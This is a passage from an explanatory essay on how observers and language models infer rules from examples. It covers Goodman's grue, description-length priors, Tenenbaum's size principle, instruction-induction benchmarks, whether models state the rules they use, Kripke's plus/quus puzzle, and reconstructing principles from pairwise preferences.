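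Pruss (2021) objects that some grue-like properties are more natural than green. Emeralds emit no visible light, which makes them "emissively black". That property is easier to define in terms of fundamental physics than green, which depends on how an object both reflects and emits light. Pruss then calls a thing "eblite" if it exists wholly before 2100 and is emissively black, or exists wholly after 2100 and is emissively white. Eblite is as contrived as grue, but it is still simpler to define in physical terms than green. The objection is weaker if naturalness only has to rank rules that conflict, because "emissively black" is more natural than "eblite". But it does show that we can't trust every property above some fixed level of naturalness.

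Sometimes the grue-like rule is the right one. A payroll program may apply one tax rate until December 31 and another from January 1. Someone who watched it only in the fall and chose the simplest rule would infer a single rate and predict the wrong tax in January. Knowing that tax rates change on set dates would help this observer more than a general preference for short rules.

### Description length in two languages

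Using a programming language instead of English puts a limit on how much the vocabulary matters. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x in a language P, written K_P(x), is the length of the shortest program in P that outputs x. If P and Q are both *universal*, meaning that each can express every possible computation, then there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

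This is the *invariance theorem*. A programmer can write an interpreter for Q in P once and put it in front of any program in Q, so translation adds at most the length of the interpreter. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) applies the same idea to emeralds. Speakers who start with "grue" and "bleen" can define "green" and "blue" once, so the definitions add the same fixed length however often the speakers use the words.

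The constant can be large, though. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as an example and notes that the constant stops mattering once strings are long enough. But rules that people infer from a few demonstrations are usually short, and a modest constant can reverse their order. Suppose "all emeralds are green" takes 10 bits in one language and "all emeralds are grue" takes 30, and the lengths are swapped in a second language. Each length has changed by only 20 bits, but the prior odds go from 2^20 to 1 (about a million to one) in favor of green to the same odds in favor of grue. Sterkenburg adds that for any given string, the difference in complexity can be made arbitrarily large by the choice of the two languages.

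*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers restricting the choice to languages that are natural in the sense of having a short compiler in a reference language. It concludes that this just moves the problem to choosing the reference language.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes another defense, that all priors of Solomonoff's kind eventually converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. However, data can change the odds between two rules only if the rules give it different probabilities. Every emerald examined before t has the same probability under "green" and "grue", so odds of a million to one between them stay the same until t, whichever rule they favor. Sterkenburg also notes that, for any two of these priors, the predictions never converge on some sequences.

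### How the demonstrator picked the examples

So far someone else has picked the inputs, and the demonstrator has only answered. When the demonstrator picks them, the choice can also be evidence. Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, studied this with a number game. A computer program accepts or rejects any whole number, and the learner sees a few numbers drawn at random from those it accepts. Suppose the numbers go up to 100 and the learner sees 10, 30, 60 and 80. If the draws are independent and every number the rule accepts is equally likely to be drawn, each example has a probability of 1 divided by the size of the rule, meaning how many numbers it accepts.

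| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Probability of drawing 10, 30, 60 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10 | (1/10)^4 = 1 in 10,000 |
| Even numbers | 50 | (1/50)^4 = 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Only 10, 30, 60 and 80 | 4 | (1/4)^4 = 1 in 256 |

The examples are 625 times as probable under "multiples of ten" as under "even numbers", because each example multiplies the ratio by five. An observer who initially thought "even numbers" ten times as likely would now favor "multiples of ten" by 62.5 to 1. This is Tenenbaum's *size principle*: smaller rules gain more support from examples that fit them, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Positive examples still can't rule out a rule that is too broad, but they can make it very improbable if they are drawn at random.

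The size principle needs to be combined with a prior, because on its own it would favor the rule that accepts only the four numbers seen over "multiples of ten" by about 39 to 1. A prior based on description length reverses this if the list takes at least six more bits to write down, since six extra bits make a rule 64 times less probable under that prior.

People playing the game generalize in a similar way. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) summarize judgments from 20 people. After seeing only 60, people spread their judgments across numbers similar to it, with no clear rule. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they followed the rule "multiples of 10", and after 60, 52, 57 and 55, they favored numbers near 50 to 60.

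The calculation changes if the examples were not drawn from the rule's own instances. Suppose someone picked four numbers between 1 and 100 without regard to the rule, happened to pick 10, 30, 60 and 80, and the program answered yes each time. The probability of picking those numbers is (1/100)^4 whatever the rule is, and all four would get a yes under both "multiples of ten" and "even numbers". The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 to 1, so the same numbers and answers are no longer evidence for the smaller rule, and only the prior can separate the two.

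Real records seldom show how their cases were selected. Suppose a record contains 20 approved expense claims, all under $100. If they were drawn at random from all the claims the clerk would approve, and half of those claims were for $100 or more, all 20 would be under $100 only about once in a million times. Under random sampling, then, the record is strong evidence for a spending limit. But if the staff only buy stationery and have never submitted a larger claim, the 20 approvals are no evidence of a limit.

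### Examples from a teacher

A cooperative teacher's examples are more informative than random draws, because the teacher picks them to rule out the alternatives a learner is likely to consider. For example, a teacher who has "even numbers" in mind and knows that the learner is also considering "multiples of ten" would show 48 rather than 30. A learner who expects this can conclude from 30 alone that the rule is "multiples of ten", although 30 fits both rules.

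Real teachers are less consistent, so suppose the teacher only tends to pick helpful numbers. The learner starts with even odds and discards any rule that doesn't fit, and the teacher picks each number with a probability proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe the intended rule. If the intended rule is "even numbers", each of the 40 even numbers that are not multiples of ten would raise that belief to 1, and each of the ten multiples of ten would leave it at 1/2. These values add up to 45, so the teacher shows 30 with a probability of 0.5/45, or 1 in 90. If the rule is "multiples of ten", the probability is 1 in 10. One example therefore favors the smaller rule by 9 to 1, compared with 5 to 1 for a random draw, and four examples picked independently in this way favor it by 6,561 to 1.

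An observer who wrongly assumes that a teacher chose the examples will be overconfident. Suppose the rule is "even numbers" and the first example is a random draw. One in five even numbers is a multiple of ten, so an observer who assumes a perfectly helpful teacher has a 20% chance of discarding the correct rule after one example. If 48 turns up later, it rules out "multiples of ten" as well, and neither rule is left. An observer who assumes the less consistent teacher would still favor "multiples of ten" by 6,561 to 1 after seeing 10, 30, 60 and 80, even if somebody picked those numbers without regard to the rule and the correct ratio is 1 to 1.

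The same mistake leads people to draw conclusions from missing examples. A teacher explaining the expense rules would include an unsigned claim if signatures mattered, so its absence suggests that they don't. But a clerk working through a pile of claims has no reason to include one. Treating a teacher's examples as arbitrary is usually a less serious error. The observer loses some evidence and may need more examples, but doesn't gain false confidence from how they were chosen.

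### What people and language models choose

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a test of how people and language models deal with examples that fit two rules. Each sentence had two features that could determine its label, such as whether its subject was a human or an animal and whether it was set indoors or outdoors. In one prompt, "The hawk is in the canyon" was labeled X and "The director is in the museum" was labeled Y, so X could stand for animals or for outdoor locations. "The hiker is in the meadow" has a human subject and an outdoor setting, so its label is Y if the subject determines the label and X if the setting does.

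When the instructions named the relevant feature, people labeled the third sentence perfectly on five of the six features, and OpenAI's best models of the time came close. When the instructions withheld the feature, people and many models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. Even then, people were right every time when the intended rule was about negation, meaning whether the sentence contained a word such as "not". The researchers suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. The experiment had fewer than ten people per feature, so the perfect score is only suggestive.

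In a second experiment, 96 people and several models labeled 20 sentences in sequence and saw the correct answer after each one. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the people, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal learner that guesses until the examples identify the feature and then makes no mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues then improved an ordinary language model by training it on just 272 ambiguous prompts covering four features. On two other features, held out of training, it matched or beat text-davinci-002. Training on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so it was practice with ambiguity that changed how the model chose between features.

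They also tried a more practical case, having a model write commands to create storage on Amazon's cloud service. Both examples happened to involve Japanese names and a data center in Japan. For a new user called Margaret Richards, text-davinci-002 sometimes kept the Japanese data center and sometimes picked another one, apparently based on her name. It changed the location much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one more example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem. An employee who meant "always use this data center" might never have thought of choosing the location by name, and could easily miss the difference in a long command.

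*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested whether models find the simplest explanation when several are valid. Its dataset, INABHYD, describes fictional worlds with invented categories. In one puzzle, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All rompuses and sarpers are dalpists, and all three people are rainy. The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. Another valid explanation is that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, but this takes three statements instead of one.

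Sun and Saparov counted an answer as weakly correct if it explained every observation and strongly correct if it matched the simplest explanation. They also scored each answer's quality by taking the average number of times each of its statements helps explain an observation and dividing by the same average for the simplest answer. In the dalpist puzzle, the one general statement helps three times and each of the three separate statements helps once, so the longer answer scores 1/3.

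On puzzles with one missing fact and one level of categories, the models generally scored above 80% on both measures of correctness. With several missing facts, adding a second level of categories cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all but one of the models in that test. In many of the shallower worlds, GPT-5.4 and o3, which are stronger at reasoning, found a valid explanation almost every time, but they found the simplest one noticeably less often, and the gap persisted in deeper worlds. Some answers repeated an observation as its own explanation, much as a lookup table does. Others added unnecessary statements or reversed a relationship, such as by claiming that all mammals are cats.

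The puzzles supply the categories, so the models don't face Goodman's problem of choosing a vocabulary. Even so, length poorly predicted which explanation people considered best. Three people with graduate degrees in science or related subjects chose among three explanations for each of 100 puzzles and were told to prefer concise ones. The quality score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time, and a method based on length agreed only 51%.

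### When demonstrator and observer share a prior

A prior gives the observer good reason to trust an inferred rule if the prior matches how often demonstrators intend each rule. If it does, and the observer is also right about how the demonstrator picks examples, then by Bayes' rule the rules that the observer infers with 90% confidence are the intended ones 90% of the time, whether they are short or long.

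Choosing a short rule doesn't prevent errors if the prior doesn't match how often each rule occurs. Suppose the record fits only two rules, "requires a receipt" and "requires a receipt and a signature", and the second takes three more bits to describe. An observer who relies on description length will give the first rule odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. If half of the offices with such records also require a signature, the observer will be wrong half the time. More records of the same kind won't correct this.

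An observer therefore needs evidence about the demonstrator as well as about the demonstrations. Two people who speak the same language and do the same job will probably find similar rules natural. The expense rules of other offices in the company are better evidence, because they show how often a signature requirement goes with a receipt requirement. Similar vocabulary is weaker evidence when the demonstrator or the observer is a language model, as the storage commands showed. A preference for short descriptions is also not enough to separate an agent's goals from its errors when the observer has to infer both.

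## How language models write a rule from examples

After seeing a few examples of a task, a language model can often answer the next case without stating any rule. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. A model can also write the rule in ordinary language, which is more useful to someone who wants a specification because people can read the text, correct it and give it to another system. Honovich and colleagues named this task *instruction induction* and proposed a way to score the rules that models write.

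### From five examples to an instruction

Their study covers 24 tasks, from writing the first letter of a word to rating how similar two sentences are. For each task, the researchers made 100 sets of demonstrations and did the following with each set:

1. They drew five demonstrations at random, such as "cat" with the output "cats".
2. They put these in a prompt which explained that a friend had read an instruction and written an output for each of the five inputs. The prompt ended with "The instruction was", and the model completed the sentence.
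3. They gave the completed instruction to an executor, which was also a language model, along with a new input such as "dog". The executor did not see the demonstrations.
4. They repeated this for the task's held-out inputs, usually 100 of them, and compared the executor's outputs with the correct ones.

The *execution accuracy* of an instruction I is its average score on n held-out inputs:

A(I) = (1/n) × Σ s(E(I, x_i), y_i)

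Here x_i is a held-out input, y_i is the correct output, and E(I, x_i) is the executor's output. For most tasks, s is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't.

The best model, text-davinci-002, averaged 43.6 out of 100 over the 24 tasks, and instructions that people wrote from the same prompt averaged 66.4. Text-davinci-002 also did best on AmbiBench, and it served as the executor here. In 23 of the 24 tasks, at least four out of five people described the task correctly, so much of the gap between 66.4 and 100 probably came from the executor. The original GPT-3, which had no special training in following instructions, scored 6.5 and often wrote no instruction.

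### Searching for a better instruction

A model's first attempt is often poor, so APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, has the model write many instructions, tests each on a few examples, and keeps the one with the best score. *BayesPO* (2026) ran APE on the same 24 tasks, using three examples to write instructions and three to choose among them, and the chosen instructions averaged 60.0%. It then altered them piece by piece in a random search guided by the model's gradients, which raised the average to 63.2%. Most of the gain came from tasks where APE had done badly. For instance, accuracy at extracting a word's second letter rose from 10% to 63%. The averages are not directly comparable with the 2022 scores because the executors were different.

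Some poor instructions will look perfect by luck when there are only three examples to test them on. An instruction that gets half of all cases right will pass all three tests one time in eight.

Another approach is to train a model to write a good instruction on the first try. *Prompt-MII* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning and tested the results on 90 datasets. From 20 examples, a trained Llama model wrote instructions that scored 0.433 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Putting 100 examples directly in the prompt scored 0.430 and took almost 13 times as much text. *GFlowPO* (2026) also used the 24 tasks, but it had Mistral-7B write the instructions and Gemma-7B follow them. Both are small, older open models, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

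If the rule can be written as a program, a computer can check it against every example. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers, such as "order all the unique elements from largest to smallest". A model wrote 64 hypotheses in English and condensed them to eight. For each one, it wrote up to eight Python programs, ran them on the examples, and used the errors to revise them for up to three rounds. This took up to 257 model calls per problem. The system learned about as many of the rules as people did, and clearly more than models that wrote a program directly.

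Models can fail to check a rule properly against the examples. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes a base model trying to find the rule that turns 4, 34, 17, 7, 5 into 17, 7, 5. The model proposed removing every number larger than the one before it and labeled this a match, although that rule would keep the 4. The rule also gave the wrong list on the next example. The model then tried about 15 more rules without checking any of them against all the examples. After reinforcement learning on combinations of simpler problems, the model systematically discarded rules that failed on earlier examples.

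### What execution accuracy cannot detect

In Honovich and colleagues' study, 24% of the instructions for forming plurals were "Add 's' to the end of each word". Anyone who follows this literally will get most nouns right but will write "childs" instead of "children". If one noun in 100 formed its plural some other way, a random test of 100 nouns would include none of these exceptions 37% of the time, and "Add 's'" would get the same perfect score as "Write the plural".

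The instruction scored even better with the actual executor, which often ignored the literal wording and wrote the correct plural, such as "lives" for "life". This can happen because the instruction affects the score in the formula only through what the executor does with it. In an extreme case, GPT-3 produced the text "The friend wrote the following output:" for the task of rewriting sentences in the passive voice. This isn't an instruction, but it often led the executor to write passive sentences, and GPT-3's instructions for this task scored higher than those of text-davinci-002. The opposite happened with antonyms, where "Reverse the input" could mean "write the opposite", but the executor reversed the letters.

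Even with a perfectly literal executor, two rules that agree on all the held-out inputs get the same score. For the first-letter task, the most common instruction from text-davinci-002 was "Write the first letter of each word". Every input in that task was a single noun, so this instruction gave the same outputs as "Write the first letter of the input". The two instructions give different outputs for "ice cream", but no test of single words could show this.

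A model can also reach a correct answer through a stranger rule than this. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 480 puzzles in which a hidden rule transforms a grid of colored cells. The models had to state the rule and produce the new grid. The prompt represented colors as numbers. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed the least frequent numbers in ascending order and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted all the demonstrations and happened to give the right answer on the test.

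When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough because people saw pictures instead of numbers, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct answers. Execution accuracy can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

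Parab and colleagues' results for list functions show a similar mismatch. Another language model judged at least one of the 64 hypotheses correct in 46.4% of trials, but the final program got the held-out example right in 62.0%. In trials where that model judged all 64 hypotheses wrong, the program still got the example right 37.0% of the time. Some of these programs may have been more accurate than the English hypotheses they were based on, and others may have been wrong in ways that a single test didn't reveal.

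### Three different failures

A wrong rule can result from at least three failures, which need different remedies. Suppose a model considers only two rules, "add 's'" and "write the plural", and the second is intended.

| Failure | Demonstrations | Rule the model writes | Its direct answer for "foot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examples leave the rule open | cat → cats | Add "s" | foots |
| The model misses a rule that the examples fix | cat → cats, child → children | Add "s" | foots |
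| The stated rule is not the one the model uses | cat → cats, child → children | Add "s" | feet |

If several rules fit the examples, the model needs another example or a better prior. If only one rule in the class fits, every other rule contradicts at least one example, so checking the written rule against every example will expose a mistake. Checking whether a model uses the rule it states requires comparing that rule with the model's direct answers. These failures can occur together, as in the last row, where the stated rule contradicts both an example and the model's own answer.

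Many experiments can't distinguish between these failures. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed eight models short records of games with hidden rules. In their version of chess, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stated one of the special chess rules correctly 55% to 65% of the time, but reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, were right less than 25% of the time. Each piece appeared at least three times per game, but three moves can fit many rules, so some of the answers marked wrong may have fitted everything the model saw. Two of the four reasoning models were also fairly small, with 32 billion parameters, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

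### When the examples do fix the rule

Liu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by listing every rule that fitted their demonstrations and confirming that, with a single exception, only one rule fitted. Their October 2026 study used 48 hidden rules, 16 in each of three forms: all conditions must hold, at least one must hold, or at least a certain number must hold. A model saw 100 or 200 items, half labeled HELP and half HURT. The researchers told the model which form the rule took and asked it to list the relevant attributes and their allowed levels (low, medium or high).

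The table gives the range across four open models. Guessing would score 50%, and the hidden rules used at most four of the seven or eight attributes.

| Form of the rule | Direct predictions correct | Stated rule's predictions correct | Average number of attributes listed | Rules fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 | 0–6% |
| At least one condition | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 | 0% |
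| At least a certain number | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 | 0% |

The models listed almost every attribute, whether or not it mattered, which makes a rule much less accurate. Suppose the real rule has two conditions that must both hold, and a model adds five irrelevant ones that each allow two of an attribute's three levels. An item that should pass will meet all five extra conditions only (2/3)^5, or 13%, of the time. The model's rule will still reject every item it should, so it will score about 57% on a balanced test. If the real rule instead requires only one of its conditions to hold, the same five additions make the model's rule accept almost everything, and the score falls to about 50%.

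The models' difficulty in applying written rules explains only a small part of the gap. When given the correct rule in plain English, they classified 76% to 100% of new items correctly. But applying their own stated rules to the same items reversed 32% to 39% of the predictions the models had got right directly.

Hints helped, but the models relied on them too much. When given the relevant attributes, the models recovered 19% to 84% of the rules that required all conditions, but none of the others. When also given the allowed levels, they recovered at least 81% of the rules in the first two forms, which is unsurprising because these hints contained the whole rule. When the researchers then added one wrong level to each attribute's list, Mistral's recovery of "at least one" rules fell from 100% to 16%, and recovery fell in every other case where it had been above zero. The demonstrations had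 not changed and still determined the correct rule, so the models seem to have mostly copied the hints without checking them.

Asking the models to reason briefly before answering did not reliably help, and neither did asking them to check their rule against every example and correct it. The models couldn't do this check reliably, though a program could have done it without error.

Training worked much better. The small model described earlier, which learned both to state rules and to predict from them, was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 3,000 rules of the "at least a certain number" form. It then recovered 94% of "all conditions" rules and 98% of "at least one condition" rules, though it had been trained on neither form. It was smaller than any of the four models that failed, so their failures weren't due to a lack of size. But the test rules used the same kinds of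 attributes and levels as the training rules, so it isn't clear that the skill would carry over to rules about ordinary text.

The four models in the main experiment have 24 to 72 billion parameters, came out between mid-2024 and January 2025, and are not reasoning models. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well the best models of late 2026 can state rules.

*InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) also gave models enough information to find the rule. Its rules rewrite strings of letters based on a few neighboring letters, such as "change a to b when it follows b". If there are two letters and the rule depends on two positions, a known algorithm can recover the rule from the outputs for a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. The researchers told the models the type of rule, the alphabet and how many positions mattered. They measured *recall*, the share of the correct rewriting rules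 that a model found; *precision*, the share of its proposed rules that were correct; and *compatibility*, which is 1 if the proposed rules reproduce every example and 0 otherwise.

One of the harder settings had four letters, four positions and three rewriting rules. A sufficient sample contains all 340 strings of up to four letters, and the models received twice that many examples. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found 63% to 73% of the individual rules, depending on the type. But its answers reproduced all the examples in only 10% to 30% of problems, and the other five models' answers never did. Giving the models more examples sharply reduced how often their answers reproduced all of them. Repeating the same examples to make the prompt equally long did much less harm, so the new examples themselves seem to have caused the difficulty.

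These models are also nearly two years old, and newer ones can infer difficult rules. Zhu (2026), in *Think Through a Bottleneck*, tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles designed to be hard for AI. When the models wrote code and revised it after seeing its errors, they scored 52% and 54% on their first attempt. Zhu then split the work into separate calls that passed on a written rule but not the reasoning behind it. This raised the first-attempt scores to 61% and 62%. Counting the best of five attempts, the scores were 77% and 87%. These results come from a different test and don't replace the *InductionBench* scores, but they are a reason not to treat those scores as a limit on current models.

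Other recent work still finds weaknesses. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compared models' predictions with a Bayesian calculation over all programs up to a fixed length. Open models solved the easiest tasks but used far more examples than necessary on harder ones. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can work out a language's grammatical features from examples. When the models couldn't recognize the language and recall its grammar, they defaulted to the features most common among the world's languages. This prior is sensible when evidence is thin, but it leads to errors when the model neglects contrary evidence.

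### Whether a model uses the rule it states

A model's direct answers can be much better than its written rule. In Honovich and colleagues' study, text-davinci-002 rewrote sentences in the passive voice perfectly after seeing five examples. Yet 98% of the instructions it wrote for this task were just to reverse the subject and the object. This would turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors", which has a different meaning and isn't passive, so the model can't have been following its written rule when it rewrote the sentences correctly.

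Much newer models also lose accuracy when they have to write a rule first. Zhu tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which ask solvers to work out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few examples. The models solved 58% and 65% on their first attempt when they answered directly, but only 25% and 33% when they wrote a rule, revised it, and passed it to a separate call that applied it. Splitting the work into isolated stages raised the rule-writing scores to 47% and 63%. With five attempts, Gemini solved 80% using the staged method and 68% by answering directly, though the staged method used more computation. Zhu suggests that writing out a rule can lose details that the model uses when it answers directly.

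Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, studied this mismatch with a dataset called ArticulateRules. It contains 29 kinds of simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", for labeling short strings of words as true or false. The researchers first checked that a model followed a rule and not a slightly different one, using altered inputs such as those with a word capitalized differently, misspelled or translated. They then asked the model to state the rule, and counted an answer as correct if it described the model's behavior on a wide range of inputs, even if it wasn't the rule they had in mind.

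On the three kinds of rules that each model classified best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on ten kinds of rules until it classified more than 90% of both ordinary and altered inputs correctly. It then failed to state the rule in any of the 200 tests. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds and scored above 15% on only one.

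Most of this work dates from before mid-2023, and later results are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues' small model learned to state rules and predict from them almost perfectly, so GPT-3's failure after training was not a general limit. Beger and colleagues found that o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a grid that matched their stated rule in over 90% of the cases examined, whether or not the grid was correct. But those models wrote the rule and the grid in the same response. Models are probably worse at describing habits that they acquired in training and have never put into words.

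Behavior that matches a model's stated rule also can't prove that the model uses that rule. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a model that seems to follow "contains the word 'lizard'" but really follows "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". The second word is made up, and the two rules would give the same result on every test that didn't include it.

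## How one written rule can produce different decisions

Executors can apply the same written rule differently, even if its wording is exactly what the demonstrator would have chosen. "Choose the more helpful answer" leaves much more room for disagreement than "Contains the word 'lizard'", although readers of the second rule might still disagree about whether "lizards" counts. Kripke's argument about addition suggests that adding text cannot by itself remove this room for disagreement, and recent experiments have measured how much remains when language models apply the rules.

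### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a person who has only ever added small numbers. Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which has this definition:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

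All her past sums fit both functions. If she meant quus and wants to use the word as she always has, she should answer 5.

Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but he thinks that if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. Goodman's puzzle about green and grue concerns which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's skeptic goes further and grants her complete knowledge of her own mind and past behavior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. An observer who is unsure what a demonstrator meant can usually ask, but the skeptic wants to know what fact the demonstrator would be reporting in reply.

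She might reply that she learned a general procedure for adding two numbers, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the skeptic answers that by "count" she may have meant *quount*. Quounting could be the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. A further rule explaining "count" would also consist of words that the skeptic could reinterpret, and so would any rule added to explain that one.

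### Three replies to the skeptic

One reply is that she means plus because she is disposed to answer 125 if asked. But some numbers are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, and she has no disposition to add those. A function that matches plus for every manageable number and gives 5 for the rest therefore fits all her dispositions too. Simon Blackburn answers that a person can have dispositions about sums she will never meet, just as a glass can be disposed to break in a distant star system it will never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be there without changing, while a person would need an impossibly large brain to add such numbers, and what she would do with that brain is weak evidence about her as she is.

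The theory that a person's dispositions determine what she means also has trouble explaining mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call this bad addition, but according to the theory she is correctly computing some other function. Jared Warren's version counts only what she would reliably say when clearheaded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubt that anyone can define the right conditions without already assuming that she means plus.

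Another reply, which Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to shared practice. It concedes that no fact about her alone settles what she means, but holds that other people are entitled to say she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and that they can correct her when she forgets to carry. Blackburn objects that a community's dispositions are finite too, so they also fit both functions. And if whatever seems right to an isolated person counts as right for her, then whatever seems right to a whole community counts as right for it.

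David Lewis replies that some meanings are privileged because they are more natural. Adding works the same way for all numbers, while the definition of quadding has an extra "or", so plus is the more natural meaning. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without comparing possible meanings to see which is the most natural.

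John McDowell instead rejects the puzzle's assumption that understanding a word always requires interpreting it. This stops the regress, but we can still ask what makes one answer correct.

People can add up a bill without settling this debate. Those who learned arithmetic in similar ways agree about 68 + 57 without consulting a rule for reading "plus". Their agreement comes largely from training and habits that are not in the text. Executors with different habits may need more text to reach the same decisions, and the extra text will help only if they interpret it the same way.

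### Inferring principles from choices

Language models make it possible to measure how far executors agree. Much of the data that AI companies use to train and rank models consists of pairwise preferences. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the record contains the choice but not the reason. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried to recover the reasons. In ordinary *constitutional AI*, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge responses. The inverse method starts from the judgments and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

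1. A language model looks at one pair of responses at a time, along with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Because many proposals are nearly identical, an algorithm groups them by similarity of meaning.
3. The method keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and votes for the first response, the second response or "not relevant". The method compares these votes with the person's choices.
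5. The method drops principles that don't help reproduce the choices, along with any that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

The goal is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)).

Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices that a model M makes when it follows constitution c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that match. It depends on M, so the best constitution for one model may not be the best for another.

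Findeis and colleagues found that two models made different decisions when following the same constitutions, or written sets of principles. They took preferences from AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgments, and reversed them all, so that a correct constitution would tell a model to pick responses it would normally reject. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 pairs of responses. On 65 new pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed choices when it followed a constitution and 27% when it had none. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing when it followed the same constitutions.

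With the original preferences, both models did about as well without a constitution as with one. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a list of principles explains the choices, because a model whose preferences already match the annotators' could score just as well without the list. Findeis and colleagues describe their constitutions as a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data.

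### The same principles with different executors

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a June 2026 paper by Eleanor Clifford, Michael Amir and colleagues, divides the work into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* decides which response each principle favors, and an *executor* turns the principles into a final choice. In the original method, the executor is a model that reads the whole list and picks a response, so nobody can see how it weighs the principles. To test how much the executor contributes, the researchers compared this model with more transparent executors, including a majority vote of the principles and a priority vote, which follows whichever relevant principle has the best record on past choices.

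The researchers ran the comparison on three datasets with six models, using up to 30 principles per list. The table gives averages over the 18 combinations. "Refined" principles come from an improved method that they also tested.

| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices that the model judge matched | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Human choices that the majority vote matched | 60.7% | 64.6% |
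| Agreement between the model judge and the majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between two models on which response a principle favors | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original principles, the model judge and the majority vote agreed on about 73% of choices. Given their accuracy, they would have agreed on about 53% if their errors had been unrelated, so sharing the principles does seem to make their decisions more alike. But in more than a quarter of cases, the choice depended on which of the two applied the principles.

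The models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they agreed on which response it favored only 72% of the time. This disagreement was partly due to inconsistency within each model, since a single model agreed with its own earlier vote only 80.5% of the time. Much of the rest came from weaker models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with each other 80% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano agreed with each of the other models only 65% to 67% of the time. The figures for particular pairs of models have wide margins of error, but they suggest that capable models interpret a principle more similarly than the overall average implies.

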